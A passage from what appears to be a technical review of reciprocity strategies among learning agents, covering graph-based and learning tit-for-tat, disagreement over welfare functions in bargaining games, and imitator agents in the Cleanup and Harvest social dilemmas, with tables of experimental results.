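| Graph tit-for-tat | 65.3 | 18.8 | −0.4 | 67.1 | 16.8 | −1.2 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 67.8 | −17.8 | −15.2 | 67.8 | −17.8 | −15.2 |

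Ordinary tit-for-tat achieves 95% of the unconditional cooperators' welfare in pairs but less than 10% in the circle. The two games use the same policies and coin values and differ only in who can help whom. The little cooperation that remains in the circle is roughly what random forgiveness alone would produce if this agent used the same settings.

The graph agent does about equally well in both games. In the circle, its welfare is within 4% of the unconditional cooperators', and it loses almost nothing to defectors. Its incentive score is about as high as the game allows. Four unconditional cooperators earn a total of 0.678 points per step, or about 0.17 each, so an agent that earns that much by cooperating and nothing by defecting would give an incentive score of 17. The graph agent's score was 18.8, which differs from 17 by less than the variation of about 4 between runs.

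In pairs, the graph agent's welfare is only 3 points higher than that of ordinary tit-for-tat, while its own results varied by 8. Searching for circles therefore adds little where players can already repay each other directly.

### The effect of each part of the rule

In a second experiment, Le Gléau and colleagues tested the three versions of continuous tit-for-tat inside the graph agent. They told the agents exactly who could help whom and how much each player was cooperating. They then repeated the third test with agents that had to work out the other players' cooperation themselves. Each figure is an average over three games.

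| Version of the rule | Circle: welfare | Circle: incentive | Circle: safety | Pairs: welfare | Pairs: incentive | Pairs: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant generosity | 64.5 | 2.9 | −6.9 | 66.7 | 2.1 | −6.6 |
| Adaptive generosity | 61.3 | 13.3 | 1.3 | 62.7 | 14.7 | 0.6 |
| Adaptive, with random forgiveness | 64.9 | 14.5 | 0.3 | 62.8 | 14.5 | −0.4 |
| The same, with detected cooperation | 57.9 | −16.0 | −14.1 | 59.9 | −7.7 | −13.2 |

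Letting the generosity g adapt, instead of fixing it at 0.3, raises the incentive score by more than 10 points in both games and removes nearly all the loss to defectors. With g fixed at 0.3, a defector in a pair still receives about 30% of full help without helping in return. It earns 0.6 points for every point it could earn by cooperating, so it has little reason to cooperate.

The evidence for random forgiveness is much weaker. Adaptive generosity lowers welfare slightly, and Le Gléau and colleagues conclude that forgiveness corrects this. In the circle, welfare rises from 61.3 to 64.9, but each average comes from three games and varied by about 3 points. In pairs, it rises by only 0.1. The argument that forgiveness gets agents out of permanent mutual defection is still sound, but these games may seldom have reached that state.

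### When the agents must detect cooperation themselves

Without perfect information, an agent with the same rule rewards defectors almost as generously as an agent with no rule. In the circle, its incentive score falls from 14.5 to −16.0 and its safety from 0.3 to −14.1 (last row of the table). Over a full game, the agent loses about 70 points to three defectors, compared with 76 for an unconditional cooperator, and a partner earns about 80 points more by defecting than by cooperating.

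Welfare falls much less, from 64.9 to 57.9, so a designer who measured only how well copies of the agent cooperate with each other would hardly notice the loss of protection.

Wang and colleagues trained a separate network to detect cooperation from screen images, but Le Gléau and colleagues use the Q-functions that the agent already has. Suppose player i takes action a in state s, and the agent wants to know whether i is helping player j. It compares the Q-function of the policy that helps j with that of the selfish policy:

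detected degree = [Q_help(s, a) − Q_self(s, a)] / [V_help(s) − V_self(s)].

V_help and V_self are the values of the state under the two policies. The agent replaces a negative result with zero, then smooths the results by giving the latest one a weight of 0.1 and the old estimate 0.9.

Le Gléau and colleagues describe the task as challenging and do not analyse the failure further, but the formula suggests a cause. A Q-value is calculated as if the player will follow the policy from the next step onwards, so a single idle step barely lowers it. In an invented example, the discount factor is 0.95 and a position is worth 5 under the helping policy and 0 under the selfish one. A player who walks towards the coin scores 5/5 = 1. A player who stands still delays the reward by only one step, so Q_help is 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 and the player scores 4.75/5 = 0.95. It can stand still for the whole game and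 score 0.95 at every step. Smoothing doesn't help, because the average is also 0.95.

AmTFT's debit is also based on Q-values, but in Coins it jumps at each theft. In Collect, an agent defects by doing nothing, so the loss doesn't appear at any single step. A running total might work better than an average. In the example, each idle step falls short of the best action by 0.25, so the total would reach a whole coin after four steps, while an honest helper's total would stay near zero.

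The detector failed even though the conditions were easy. All the agents used the same trained cooperative policy, so the detector compared the others' behavior with the policy they actually followed when they cooperated. An agent that collected coins differently would presumably be harder to judge.

Detectors that read too low would instead erode cooperation. If all the agents cooperate fully but each detector reads the others 10% too low, every agent appears, by its own readings, to give more than it receives, and g falls by 0.06 per step until it reaches zero after five steps. Cooperation then shrinks by 4% per step, halving every 17 steps, except when random forgiveness interrupts the decline. The adaptive generosity that protects the agent from defectors thus depends on accurate readings.

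The agents did better at detecting who could help whom. For each player, the agent estimates how much the group would gain if that player helped each of the others, then divides each gain by the largest. Using this estimate, the agents earned much less than agents given the true pattern, but more than they would have by defecting. Le Gléau and colleagues also tested a game that changed from pairs to a circle halfway through, at step 250. With the same weight of 0.1 on each new reading, an old pattern loses half its influence in about 7 steps and nine-tenths in 22, so the agent can adjust to such a change fairly quickly.

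Le Gléau and colleagues do not state whether the agents in their main comparison were told who was cooperating or had to detect it. They were most likely told, because the graph agent's scores in the circle (65.3, 18.8 and −0.4) are close to those of the agents that received this information and very far from those of the agents that did not. If so, the comparison shows that a search for circles can sustain cooperation when agents know who is cooperating, but it does not solve the problem of detecting who is.

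### Larger groups and hidden actions

Even the detecting agent has to see the whole grid and every player's actions. It also needs Q-functions, so a designer can't train it with simple policy gradient. Both requirements would rule this agent out for Fishery.

The number of policies is another obstacle in larger groups. One reordered network is enough for Collect, but in a game where helping one player takes different skills from helping another, each additional player doubles the number of policies to train. Le Gléau and colleagues suggest training a single network that takes the vector of cooperation degrees as part of its input. This network could also represent intermediate degrees directly, so the agent would no longer need to toss a coin every five steps.

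Agents can repay help indirectly through reputation as well as through circles. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies language-model agents that share reputations through gossip, so an agent can earn help from players it has never met. The group must keep assessing and sharing everyone's reputation. In the simplest scheme, called image scoring, a player's reputation depends only on whether it has helped others. The graph agent judges potential recipients in a similar way, so agent 3 cuts its help to agent 4 for refusing to help a defector. More elaborate schemes also consider the reputation of the player being helped or refused, which would allow agent 3 to treat that refusal as justified.

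## Reciprocators that disagree about what cooperation is

Two agents that retaliate against departures from cooperation need to agree on what cooperation is. Otherwise, each may mistake the other's attempt to cooperate for a defection and retaliate. Le Gléau and colleagues' agents avoided this problem because they all used the same cooperative policy. Agents built by different developers might not share a policy. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, warns that independently developed systems could use different rules for choosing among reasonable agreements.

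### Retaliation between two honest cooperators

In an asymmetric donation game from *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025), player A can give up 1 point per round to give player B 3 points, and B can give up 1 point to give A 2. If both always give, A gains 1 point per round and B gains 2.

Suppose B's designer trained it to maximise the sum of rewards. By that standard, both players should give in every round, for a total of 3 points. A's designer used a fairness-weighted sum, which subtracts the gap between the two players' rewards from the total. On that measure, giving in every round scores 3 − 1 = 2. If A skips every fourth gift, both players average 1.25 points, and the score is 2.5. A therefore plans to give three times and then skip once, and expects B to give every time.

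Each agent enforces its own standard with tit-for-tat. If the other withholds a gift it should have given, the agent withholds its own gift in the next round.

| Round | A | B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | gives | gives | Both standards require it |
| 4 | withholds | gives | A takes its planned skip |
| 5 | gives | withholds | B retaliates for round 4 |
| 6 | withholds | gives | A retaliates for round 5 |
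| 7 | gives | withholds | B retaliates for round 6 |

The two keep taking turns like this, and from round 4 on, A averages 0.5 points a round and B averages 1. Each earns less than it would have under either standard. If they retaliated for two rounds instead of one, their retaliation would overlap, and from round 6 both would withhold forever and earn nothing.

The conflict disappears if the agents swap welfare functions. A then gives in every round, even though B would let it skip some gifts. Disagreement causes conflict here only when each agent has the welfare function that favours itself, which is the one a self-interested designer would choose.

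Plain tit-for-tat favors equal giving over equal payoffs. An agent that copies its partner's last move makes both players give about equally often, so over a long game B earns about twice as much as A. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* calls this proportional outcome fair and distinguishes it from equality. With these payoffs, the paper's formula implies that A could enforce equal average payoffs with a different rule, whatever B does, if the discount factor is at least 0.75.

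### Bargaining problems and welfare functions

Stastny and colleagues study this difficulty in what they call bargaining problems, games with several Pareto-optimal equilibria where the players disagree about which is best. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Normative disagreement arises when developers separately train their agents on inconsistent welfare functions.

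Their simplest example is an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players each choose a concert and earn nothing unless they choose the same one.

| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum | Lower reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A shared fair coin decides | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

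Bach gives the highest sum (utilitarian welfare), Stravinsky gives the worse-off player the most (egalitarian welfare), and the coin gives the highest product (Nash welfare). All three welfare functions are impartial, so swapping the players' labels does not change an outcome's score. Impartiality rules out some demands, since no reasonable impartial function would favour an equilibrium that pays 1 and 11 over one that pays 15 and 10. But it doesn't settle the choice between Bach and Stravinsky.

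In the symmetric version, the two concerts have payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3). Choosing between them with a shared fair coin flip gives each player 2.5 on average and is acceptable under every impartial welfare function. Stastny and colleagues therefore focus on asymmetric games, where reasonable designers can disagree even if none is trying to gain an advantage.

### Cross-play in four games

Stastny and colleagues measured the damage by comparing self-play between agents trained together with cross-play between agents trained separately. They used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins, repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, and an asymmetric version of Coins.

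In asymmetric Coins, a cooperation coin and a disagreement coin appear at once. Both players must step onto the cooperation coin together to collect it, and one gains more from it than the other. Only the player whose colour matches the disagreement coin can collect it. The players earn the highest total by always taking the cooperation coin, but a designer who cares about equality would sometimes let the less fortunate player take a disagreement coin without punishment.

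Some amTFT agents used cooperative policies trained on the sum of the players' rewards. Others used policies trained on a fairness-weighted sum, which subtracts a multiple of the expected gap between the players' recent rewards. The researchers also tested LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), in which each learner accounts for how its behaviour will change what its partner learns. LOLA has no explicit welfare function, but different training runs settled on different concerts in Bach or Stravinsky, so separately trained learners often failed to coordinate.

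Stastny and colleagues scored each pair from 0 (a complete failure to cooperate) to 1 (the best result possible under either welfare function). Separately trained agents usually cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as they did in ordinary Coins. In the two asymmetric games, separately trained agents scored slightly lower than agents trained together if their welfare functions matched, and much lower if they differed.

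amTFT failed in different ways in the two asymmetric games. In Bach or Stravinsky, it did not count the partner's choice of the other concert as a defection, so each agent kept going to its own preferred concert. In asymmetric Coins, it counted some of the partner's attempts at fairness as defections and punished them.

### Checking for disagreement before punishing

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is amTFT(W), where W is a set of acceptable welfare functions. The agent starts with one function from the set, chosen at random or by preference. If it detects that its partner is following a different welfare function, it draws again from its set instead of punishing. It retaliates only if it detects a real defection.

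Suppose two agents in Bach or Stravinsky both accept the utilitarian and egalitarian functions but start with different ones. If they redraw at random, they have a one-in-two chance of matching each time, so they need two redraws on average. In this game, coordination failed only when the agents' sets had no function in common.

The cross-play scores for asymmetric Coins show how much flexibility can help:

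| First player accepts | Second player accepts sum only | Second player accepts fairness-weighted only | Second player accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Fairness-weighted only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

If the first player accepts only the sum and the second only the fairness-weighted sum, the pair scores 0.12. If either player accepts both functions, the score rises to at least 0.69. If the first player accepts only the fairness-weighted sum and the second only the sum, the disagreement does almost no harm, and the pair scores 0.92. The donation game suggests that this is probably because each player then has the function that favours its partner, so neither does anything the other would punish.

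### Whether a wider set can hurt

Stastny and colleagues argue that if one player accepts additional welfare functions, both players do at least as well as before. Their scores only partly support this. In twelve comparisons from their table, one player moves from a single function to both while the other's set stays the same. The score rises in six, falls in four and stays the same in two. Three of the falls are small, and the researchers give no margins of error for these scores. The largest fall, from 0.82 to 0.69, occurs when both players use the sum and the second also accepts the fairness-weighted function. The second player may have mistaken a harmless variation in the first player's behaviour for disagreement and switched to a function that the first player punished.

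These scores measure how well the pair does, but a designer may care only about one player's reward. In Bach or Stravinsky, suppose that each designer either insists on its preferred welfare function or accepts both. If both accept both, the agents settle on each concert half the time. Ignoring the rounds they need to reach agreement, the average rewards are:

| | Player 2 insists on egalitarian | Player 2 accepts both |
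|---|---|---|
| Player 1 insists on utilitarian | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1 accepts both | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If player 2 insists, both players gain when player 1 becomes flexible. But if player 2 is already flexible, player 1 loses a point by becoming flexible too. The claim that widening never hurts is therefore false when the partner is flexible.

Choosing which functions to accept is itself a game of Chicken. Each designer wants to insist on their favourite function if the other will give way, but both get nothing if both insist. With these payoffs, insisting is the better choice if the other designer insists with a probability below one-third. An agent could compromise by accepting both functions but drawing its favourite more often. If player 1 drew the utilitarian function 90% of the time, it would do better against a flexible partner but need ten redraws on average, instead of two, to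 match a partner that insisted on the egalitarian one.

Stastny and colleagues prove that some of this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose player 1 follows its part of the Bach equilibrium while player 2 follows its part of the Stravinsky equilibrium. Player 1 cannot earn more than 2, because otherwise it would gain by departing from the Stravinsky equilibrium, which would then not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, player 2 cannot earn more than 1. To do better than this with partners who hold different welfare functions, an agent must give up its equilibrium policy, which leaves it open to exploitation.

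Designers may still avoid the worst outcome without giving up their preferred demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that can read each other's code. Two such programs can compute what they would do by default and, if the result is inefficient, switch to an outcome that is better for both. If they don't both name the same outcome, they keep to the default. Under mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player loses nothing by being willing to renegotiate at least up to the lowest reward it would get in any efficient outcome.

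In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, that means 2 points for player 1 and 1 for player 2. A shared lottery with equal chances of Bach, Stravinsky and separate concerts would produce these averages. This is worse than full agreement but much better than permanent failure. However, amTFT agents see only each other's moves and rewards, so they cannot check whether a partner is willing to renegotiate.

### Judging the partner's learning algorithm

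The agents described so far finish training before they meet, so a designer can compare the partner's moves with a fixed cooperative policy. If both agents are still learning, a willing cooperator will make many mistakes at first, and amTFT could punish it for them. Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, therefore designed learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT), which applies reciprocity to the partner's learning algorithm. L-TFT cooperates with a partner that seems to be learning to maximise the agreed welfare function and punishes one that does not.

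Clifton and Riché describe two games. The agents play the base game, such as Coins, and their designers play a learning game. Each designer chooses a learning algorithm, and the designer's payoff is their agent's long-run average reward. A pair of algorithms is a learning equilibrium if neither designer could gain by choosing another algorithm. It is a welfare-optimal learning equilibrium if it also maximises a chosen welfare function.

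An L-TFT agent keeps learning four things as it plays:

- a cooperative policy, trained on the sum of the two players' rewards
- a punishment policy, trained to minimise the partner's reward
- a model of how the partner would act if it were learning to maximise the same sum
- a flexible model that simply learns to predict the partner's actions, whatever their purpose

The agent trains the cooperative and punishment policies with double DQN, a variant of the deep Q-network. The cooperative model assumes that the partner chooses actions with higher Q-values more often and becomes less random over time. It estimates how random the partner was at the start.

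After each 20-step episode, the agent tests whether the cooperative model explains the partner's recent actions about as well as the flexible model does. It resamples the recorded actions many times and each time calculates how much better the cooperative model fits than the flexible one. It then takes a chosen quantile, q, of these differences, averages it with the results from earlier episodes, and infers defection if the average is below zero. With q = 0.95, about 95% of the differences must favour the flexible model, so a higher q requires stronger evidence before the agent punishes.

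The test treats actions with Q-values within 0.25 of each other as equally good, to avoid false alarms when two routes to a coin are equally short.

If the agent detects a defection, it punishes for one episode and announces the punishment. A partner that also uses L-TFT then doesn't retaliate or learn from the punishment. In the donation game, such announcements would stop A from retaliating against B's retaliation and raise their averages from 0.5 to 0.75 and from 1 to 1.5. But B would still punish every skipped gift, because the two would still disagree about what A should give.

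### How L-TFT performed

Clifton and Riché tested L-TFT in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins. In both games, two copies with q = 0.95 learned to cooperate fully. Against a selfish learner, L-TFT punished successfully but earned little itself.

The researchers also built an exploiter that runs L-TFT's test on its own behaviour and acts selfishly whenever it predicts that the test won't detect this. Even when the exploiter had the correct q, it eventually cooperated, apparently because it learned to predict punishment.

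L-TFT was more vulnerable in shorter games. In a 4,000-step Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per step and mutual defection −2. Two L-TFT agents with q = 0.95 averaged −1.11 each. When an exploiter that knew q replaced one of them, the exploiter averaged −0.98 and the remaining L-TFT agent −1.41. The exploiter's gain of 0.13 is small, with standard errors of up to 0.1, but it suggests that two L-TFT agents are not quite a learning equilibrium in a game of this length.

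Clifton and Riché then let one designer choose q for an L-TFT agent while the other chose between L-TFT and an exploiter, each with its own q. In the only equilibrium, the second designer used an exploiter 12% of the time, and the average rewards were −1.23 and −1.08. Every pairing was cooperating almost fully by the end of training, so exploitation was mostly a problem early on.

L-TFT tolerates a partner's early mistakes, but it would eventually punish a partner that learned to maximise a different welfare function, such as a fairness-weighted sum, because that partner would fail its test. The designers must therefore agree on a welfare function, and on the kind of algorithm that will maximise it, before their agents meet. Clifton and Riché leave open which function designers should choose. They also assume that each agent knows the other's rewards, although a designer could benefit from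 misrepresenting them. Some functions are harder to train on than others. Ordinary Q-learning can maximise a sum of rewards, but Nash welfare multiplies the players' long-run rewards, so it cannot be split into separate rewards for each step.

### Reciprocity under unequal payoffs

Recent experiments with people suggest that reciprocity can persist despite unequal payoffs if the players still agree on a goal. In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) studied more than 1,600 people who repeatedly decided how much of their income to contribute to a shared fund. In one version, the benefit grew in proportion to contributions, and giving everything was an obvious goal. Players in pairs responded strongly to their partner's last contribution. They gave about 70% of their income when they were equal, and about 55% even when the richer player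 was less productive.

In another version, the fund paid out only if contributions reached a threshold. If one player had 36 tokens, the other had 12 and both were equally productive, the pair needed 24. They could each give 12, which was all the poorer player had, or each give half of their tokens, which meant 18 from the richer player and 6 from the poorer. Pairs with unequal incomes reached the threshold less often, especially in early rounds, and reciprocity explained little of their behaviour. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang suggest that the players had different ideas of which division was fair.

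People often solve a symmetric conflict by taking turns. In *Compromise or Alternation?*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) had pairs play 20 rounds of a game like Bach or Stravinsky, with a third option that paid each player 100. Pairs coordinated least when the inequality was greatest, with the other two options paying 250 to one player and 50 to the other. But taking turns, which gave each player 150 on average, was the most common strategy at every level of inequality. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, taking turns would give player 1 twice as much as player 2, so the players could still disagree about whether it was fair.

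Evidence from artificial agents is mixed. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that language-model agents acted symmetrically when their valuations differed slightly but switched abruptly to selfish play when the gap was large. But the learners in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* cooperated as well with asymmetric payoffs as with symmetric ones in three matrix games.

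One response is to compare each player's reward with what that player could have earned. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness over Equality*, using a version of Coins where one agent earned 0.5 points per coin and the other 1.5. Two perfect cooperators would earn very different amounts, so an agent trained to reduce the gap could mistake the other's natural advantage for selfishness. The same problem arose in Harvest, where ten agents share apples that grow back only if some remain on the trees. Agents with low rewards used a beam to remove those with high rewards, because this narrowed the gap.

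Demir and colleagues rescaled each agent's recent reward so that the lowest it had received so far became 0 and the highest became 1. They also gave agents with more influence a stronger incentive to be fair, and let agents share information locally. With these changes, agents in Coins learned to collect only their own coins, and those in Harvest stopped targeting the better-off agents.

Rescaling reduces the disagreement between welfare functions but doesn't always remove it. In the donation game, A's possible rewards run from −1 to 2 and B's from −1 to 3. If equality were measured on rescaled rewards, A could skip one gift in 13 instead of one in four, but a partner that maximised the sum would still punish the skipped gift as a defection.

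## Reciprocity built into the reward instead of a switch

amTFT and L-TFT can recognise a defection only after a designer has defined cooperation. Eccles and colleagues designed an agent that doesn't need this definition. It earns extra reward for treating its partner about as well as the partner has treated it, and it learns to do this by ordinary reinforcement learning. It has no separate cooperative and defecting policies to switch between. The researchers could therefore test reciprocity in five-player games where amTFT would be hard to apply, but the agent's responses were harder for a partner to learn from.

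### Innovators and imitators

Eccles and colleagues call the agent that reciprocates an imitator, and the selfish learner it trains with an innovator. Both learn by the same policy-gradient algorithm. The innovator's only reward is its own points in the game. The imitator gets its own points plus an intrinsic reward, meaning one that the designer adds to the game:

intrinsic reward = −(imitator's niceness − innovator's niceness)²

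Niceness measures how much a player has recently helped or harmed the other. A difference of 1 in niceness lowers the imitator's reward by 1 point before scaling, and a difference of 2 lowers it by 4. The designer scales this penalty with a weight that has to suit the game. Across the games and variants that Eccles and colleagues tested, the weight ranged from 0.02 to 3.

The penalty works in both directions, so an imitator also loses reward if it is nicer than the innovator. In Coins, the imitator's ordinary reward already encourages it to steal. The intrinsic reward discourages stealing as long as the innovator leaves the imitator's coins alone, but this effect weakens once the innovator steals.

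The formula doesn't favour a high level of niceness, since two players who both steal match each other as well as two who don't. Eccles and colleagues therefore want imitators to behave well early in training, because otherwise the innovator may never discover that cooperation gets a good response. They also want imitators to respond within a single episode (one complete game). If an imitator changed only from one episode to the next, the innovator could not learn that its actions had caused the change.

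### How long an imitator remembers

In one variant of the imitator, the designer writes the measure of niceness by hand. For Coins, a player scores −1 when it takes the other's coin and 0 for anything else. The imitator adds up these scores but discounts old ones:

niceness = n(now) + γ n(one step ago) + γ² n(two steps ago) + …

Here n is the score for a single action. Eccles and colleagues set γ to 0.95 in all their experiments, so a theft loses half its weight after about 14 steps and 92% after 50. A CCC agent instead averages its rewards over the whole game.

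A higher γ makes the imitator easier to provoke and less forgiving. Suppose neither player has stolen recently and the innovator then steals a coin. Its niceness falls to −1 and slowly recovers. If the imitator steals a coin in return, its own niceness also falls to −1. This brings the two niceness values closer together only while the innovator's is still below −0.5, which lasts for 13 steps. After that, retaliation would widen the gap, so the intrinsic reward discourages it. With γ = 0.99, the imitator would have 68 steps in which to retaliate, but the innovator's niceness would also take much longer to recover.

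### The niceness network

The other variant learns what counts as nice. A neural network, which Eccles and colleagues call the niceness network, makes two estimates of the imitator's future reward. V is the expected reward given the innovator's current situation, and Q is the expected reward given that situation and the innovator's next action. The niceness of the action is the difference:

n = Q − V

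A positive value means the action leaves the imitator better off than the innovator's usual behaviour would. The network learns from the innovator's observations and actions and the imitator's own rewards, so the imitator does not need access to the innovator's rewards.

Unlike amTFT's debit, niceness measures what the imitator gained or lost, so it falls when a partner gives up points to harm the imitator. AmTFT compares an action with what a cooperator would have done, while the niceness network compares it with what this innovator usually does. If the estimates were exact, an innovator's niceness would average zero even if it stole every coin it could reach. The imitator can still match the innovator, because the same network rates the imitator's actions on the same scale. Against an innovator that usually steals, an imitator that left coins alone would score above zero, and the difference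 between their scores would reduce its reward.

The imitator rates its own actions as if it were in the innovator's position, which works only if both players have the same actions, the same kind of observations and the same payoffs. In Coins, Eccles and colleagues had to swap the colours in the innovator's view so that each player saw its own coins in the same colour. They say the method does not apply to asymmetric games. Designers can therefore avoid defining cooperation only if the game is symmetric, and in symmetric games they are less likely to disagree about the definition anyway.

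The researchers checked the network on 100 games of Coins played by trained agents. On average, it rated taking the wrong coin at −0.35 and all other actions close to zero. The victim of a theft loses 2 points, but the rating may be smaller because V already includes most of that loss. If those 2 points were the only effect and the estimates were exact, a rating of −0.35 would mean that V reflected about an 82% chance of theft just before it happened. Unlike amTFT's debit, the network's ratings were also negative for steps towards the other player's coin.

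### Correcting for unfamiliar actions

The network trains only on the innovator's behaviour. If the innovator has almost stopped stealing, the network has few thefts to learn from and may misjudge the effect of a theft by the imitator. To address this, Eccles and colleagues discourage the imitator from doing things the innovator rarely does, whereas amTFT's designers added off-path training.

The imitator estimates the innovator's policy, and its training includes a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. The divergence measures how far the imitator's action probabilities depart from the innovator's, and it grows quickly when the imitator often takes actions the innovator rarely takes. Suppose the imitator takes an action with probability 0.1. The action adds 0.1 × ln 2 ≈ 0.07 to the divergence if the innovator takes it with probability 0.05, and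 0.1 × ln 100 ≈ 0.46 if the innovator's probability is only 0.001.

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* introduces the Reciprocator, a later agent that had trouble with a similar baseline. It keeps a running balance of how much its partner has helped or harmed it, minus what it has done in return. Its extra reward is this balance multiplied by the effect of its current action on the partner. If the partner has reduced the Reciprocator's reward by 2 points and the Reciprocator then reduces the partner's by 2, it earns an extra (−2) × (−2) = 4 and the balance returns to zero. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two selfish learners averaged −1.98 each, close to the −2 of mutual defection. When a Reciprocator replaced one of them, it averaged −1.03 and its selfish partner −1.06, close to the −1 of mutual cooperation.

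However, the Reciprocator also compares its partner's actions with the partner's usual behaviour. In one version of the experiment, a selfish partner learned to cooperate so predictably that its actions stopped affecting the balance. The Reciprocator's extra reward faded, and it began to exploit the partner. The partner then defected more, which revived the balance and restored cooperation, and the cycle repeated. An imitator's divergence penalty should partly protect it from this cycle, since it penalises the imitator for defecting when the innovator has stopped.

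### Cleanup and Harvest

Besides Coins, Eccles and colleagues used two five-player games from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). In both, a player earns 1 point for each apple it collects, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each player sees only a 15 × 15 area around itself. Players can also fire a beam, which takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the player it hits.

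In Cleanup, apples grow in a field while waste builds up in a river some distance away. The more waste there is, the more slowly the apples grow, and above a certain level none grow at all. Each episode starts with waste just above that level, so nobody can earn anything until somebody cleans. Cleaning brings no direct reward and takes time away from collecting apples. The hand-coded measure of niceness gives a player 1 point each time it removes waste.

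The danger in Harvest is eating too many apples, because an apple regrows faster when there are others within two steps of its spot. With three or more nearby, it returns with probability 0.05 per step, or after 20 steps on average. With two it takes about 50 steps, with one about 200, and with none it never returns. The hand-coded measure scores each apple a player eats by the number of apples near it, up to three, so eating the last apple in a patch scores zero. Eccles and colleagues consider this an approximation, because Harvest has no clear measure of cooperation.

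To check that these games are social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues trained agents in altered versions that forced some players to cooperate or defect. In Cleanup, for example, they took away some players' ability to clean. For each number of other cooperators, they then compared what a player would earn by cooperating with what it would earn by defecting. Both games met their definition of a dilemma. People face the same conflict in Cleanup. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) found that groups earned more when their members contributed more, but within a group, those who contributed more collected fewer apples.

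### One selfish learner and four imitators

In the five-player experiments, one innovator trained with four imitators, each of which compared its niceness with the innovator's. This gives the innovator a lot of influence. In an invented example, a player who cleans a patch of waste gives up the time it needs to collect 1 apple, and the cleaning produces 2 extra apples, which the five players share equally. A player who cleans alone gets back 0.4 apples, so it loses 0.6 overall. If all four imitators follow the innovator's example, the group cleans five patches and the innovator gets back 2 apples, so it gains 1 overall.

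In Cleanup, groups with either kind of imitator earned far more than groups of selfish learners and removed far more waste. The niceness network had to learn that cleaning was helpful, but it came close to the hand-coded measure by the end of training. The players contributed fairly equally. In a typical game, the innovator went to clean the river from time to time and several imitators joined it, which kept apples growing throughout the episode.

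In Harvest, the selfish learners' total reward rose at first as they learned to collect apples. It then fell because they became so efficient that they stripped the field early in each episode. Eccles and colleagues measured sustainability as the average share of the episode that had passed when a player collected an apple. Even collection would score 0.5, but the selfish learners scored 0.1. If they collected at a steady rate until the apples ran out, the field was bare after about 200 of the 1,000 steps.

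Groups with imitators went through the same collapse but recovered in both total reward and sustainability. The recovery came sooner and went further with the hand-coded measure than with the niceness network. The researchers stopped the hand-coded runs early, once they were consistently ahead. A rough measure written by someone who knows how apples regrow therefore guided the agents better than a learned one. The groups using the network still came close to stripping the field during an episode. Eccles and colleagues suggest that each player's actions affect the others more when apples are scarce, which makes it easier for the network to tell which actions do harm.

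*The Imitation Game* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a shorter account of the same work, adds that every player in these groups, including the imitators, did better than players in the selfish groups. Neither account gives scores for Safety or IncentC, so it is unclear how much an imitator would lose to a partner who never cooperates.

The results also depend on the imitators having a single player to follow. If two of the five players were selfish and the three imitators matched their average, each imitator would respond only half as strongly to one selfish player's cleaning. In the invented example, if a selfish player cleaned one patch, the imitators would clean another 1.5 between them. The selfish player would get back 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 apple for the 1 it gave up, so it would have no reason to clean.

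### Is reciprocity responsible?

Three further tests in Cleanup suggest that the imitators did not simply become more cooperative, with the innovator benefiting from this. That was a possible explanation because four of the five players had an altered reward.

Eccles and colleagues measured how strongly the players influenced each other. They trained a network on recorded games to predict each player's next action, then measured how much information about one player it used to predict another's action.

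| Type of imitator | Innovator's influence on imitators | Imitators' influence on innovator | Imitators' influence on each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded measure | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Niceness network | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

In both groups, the innovator influenced the imitators more than they influenced it or each other. Its influence on them was about three times as strong as theirs on it with the hand-coded measure, but only 1.7 times as strong with the niceness network. The influence between selfish learners was 0.27. The three groups had separate prediction networks, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. Still, imitators with a learned measure seem to follow the innovator less closely.

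The researchers also removed parts of the imitator. When they kept the penalty for departing from the innovator's policy but removed the reward for matching its niceness, the group did no better than selfish learners. This imitator copies the innovator's general habits but does not respond to what the innovator has just done, so the innovator has nothing to gain by cleaning. When they kept the niceness reward and removed the policy penalty, cooperation often emerged, but results varied more between runs.

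In the last test, the researchers took an innovator that had learned to clean alongside four imitators and put several copies of it in a game without imitators, where the copies kept learning. Contributions and total reward fell quickly. The innovator had learned to clean because imitators followed its example, and the copies stopped cleaning once nobody did. A designer who uses imitators to get selfish agents to cooperate therefore has to keep the imitators in the game.

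Hughes and colleagues had earlier added a different term to the reward in the same games, a penalty for earning more than others, which they compare to guilt. Five agents with this penalty cooperated in Cleanup, but it did not make them respond to a free rider, and the researchers found them quite exploitable. An imitator compares conduct instead of earnings, so it has a reason to stop cleaning when the innovator does.

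### A less clear response than amTFT's

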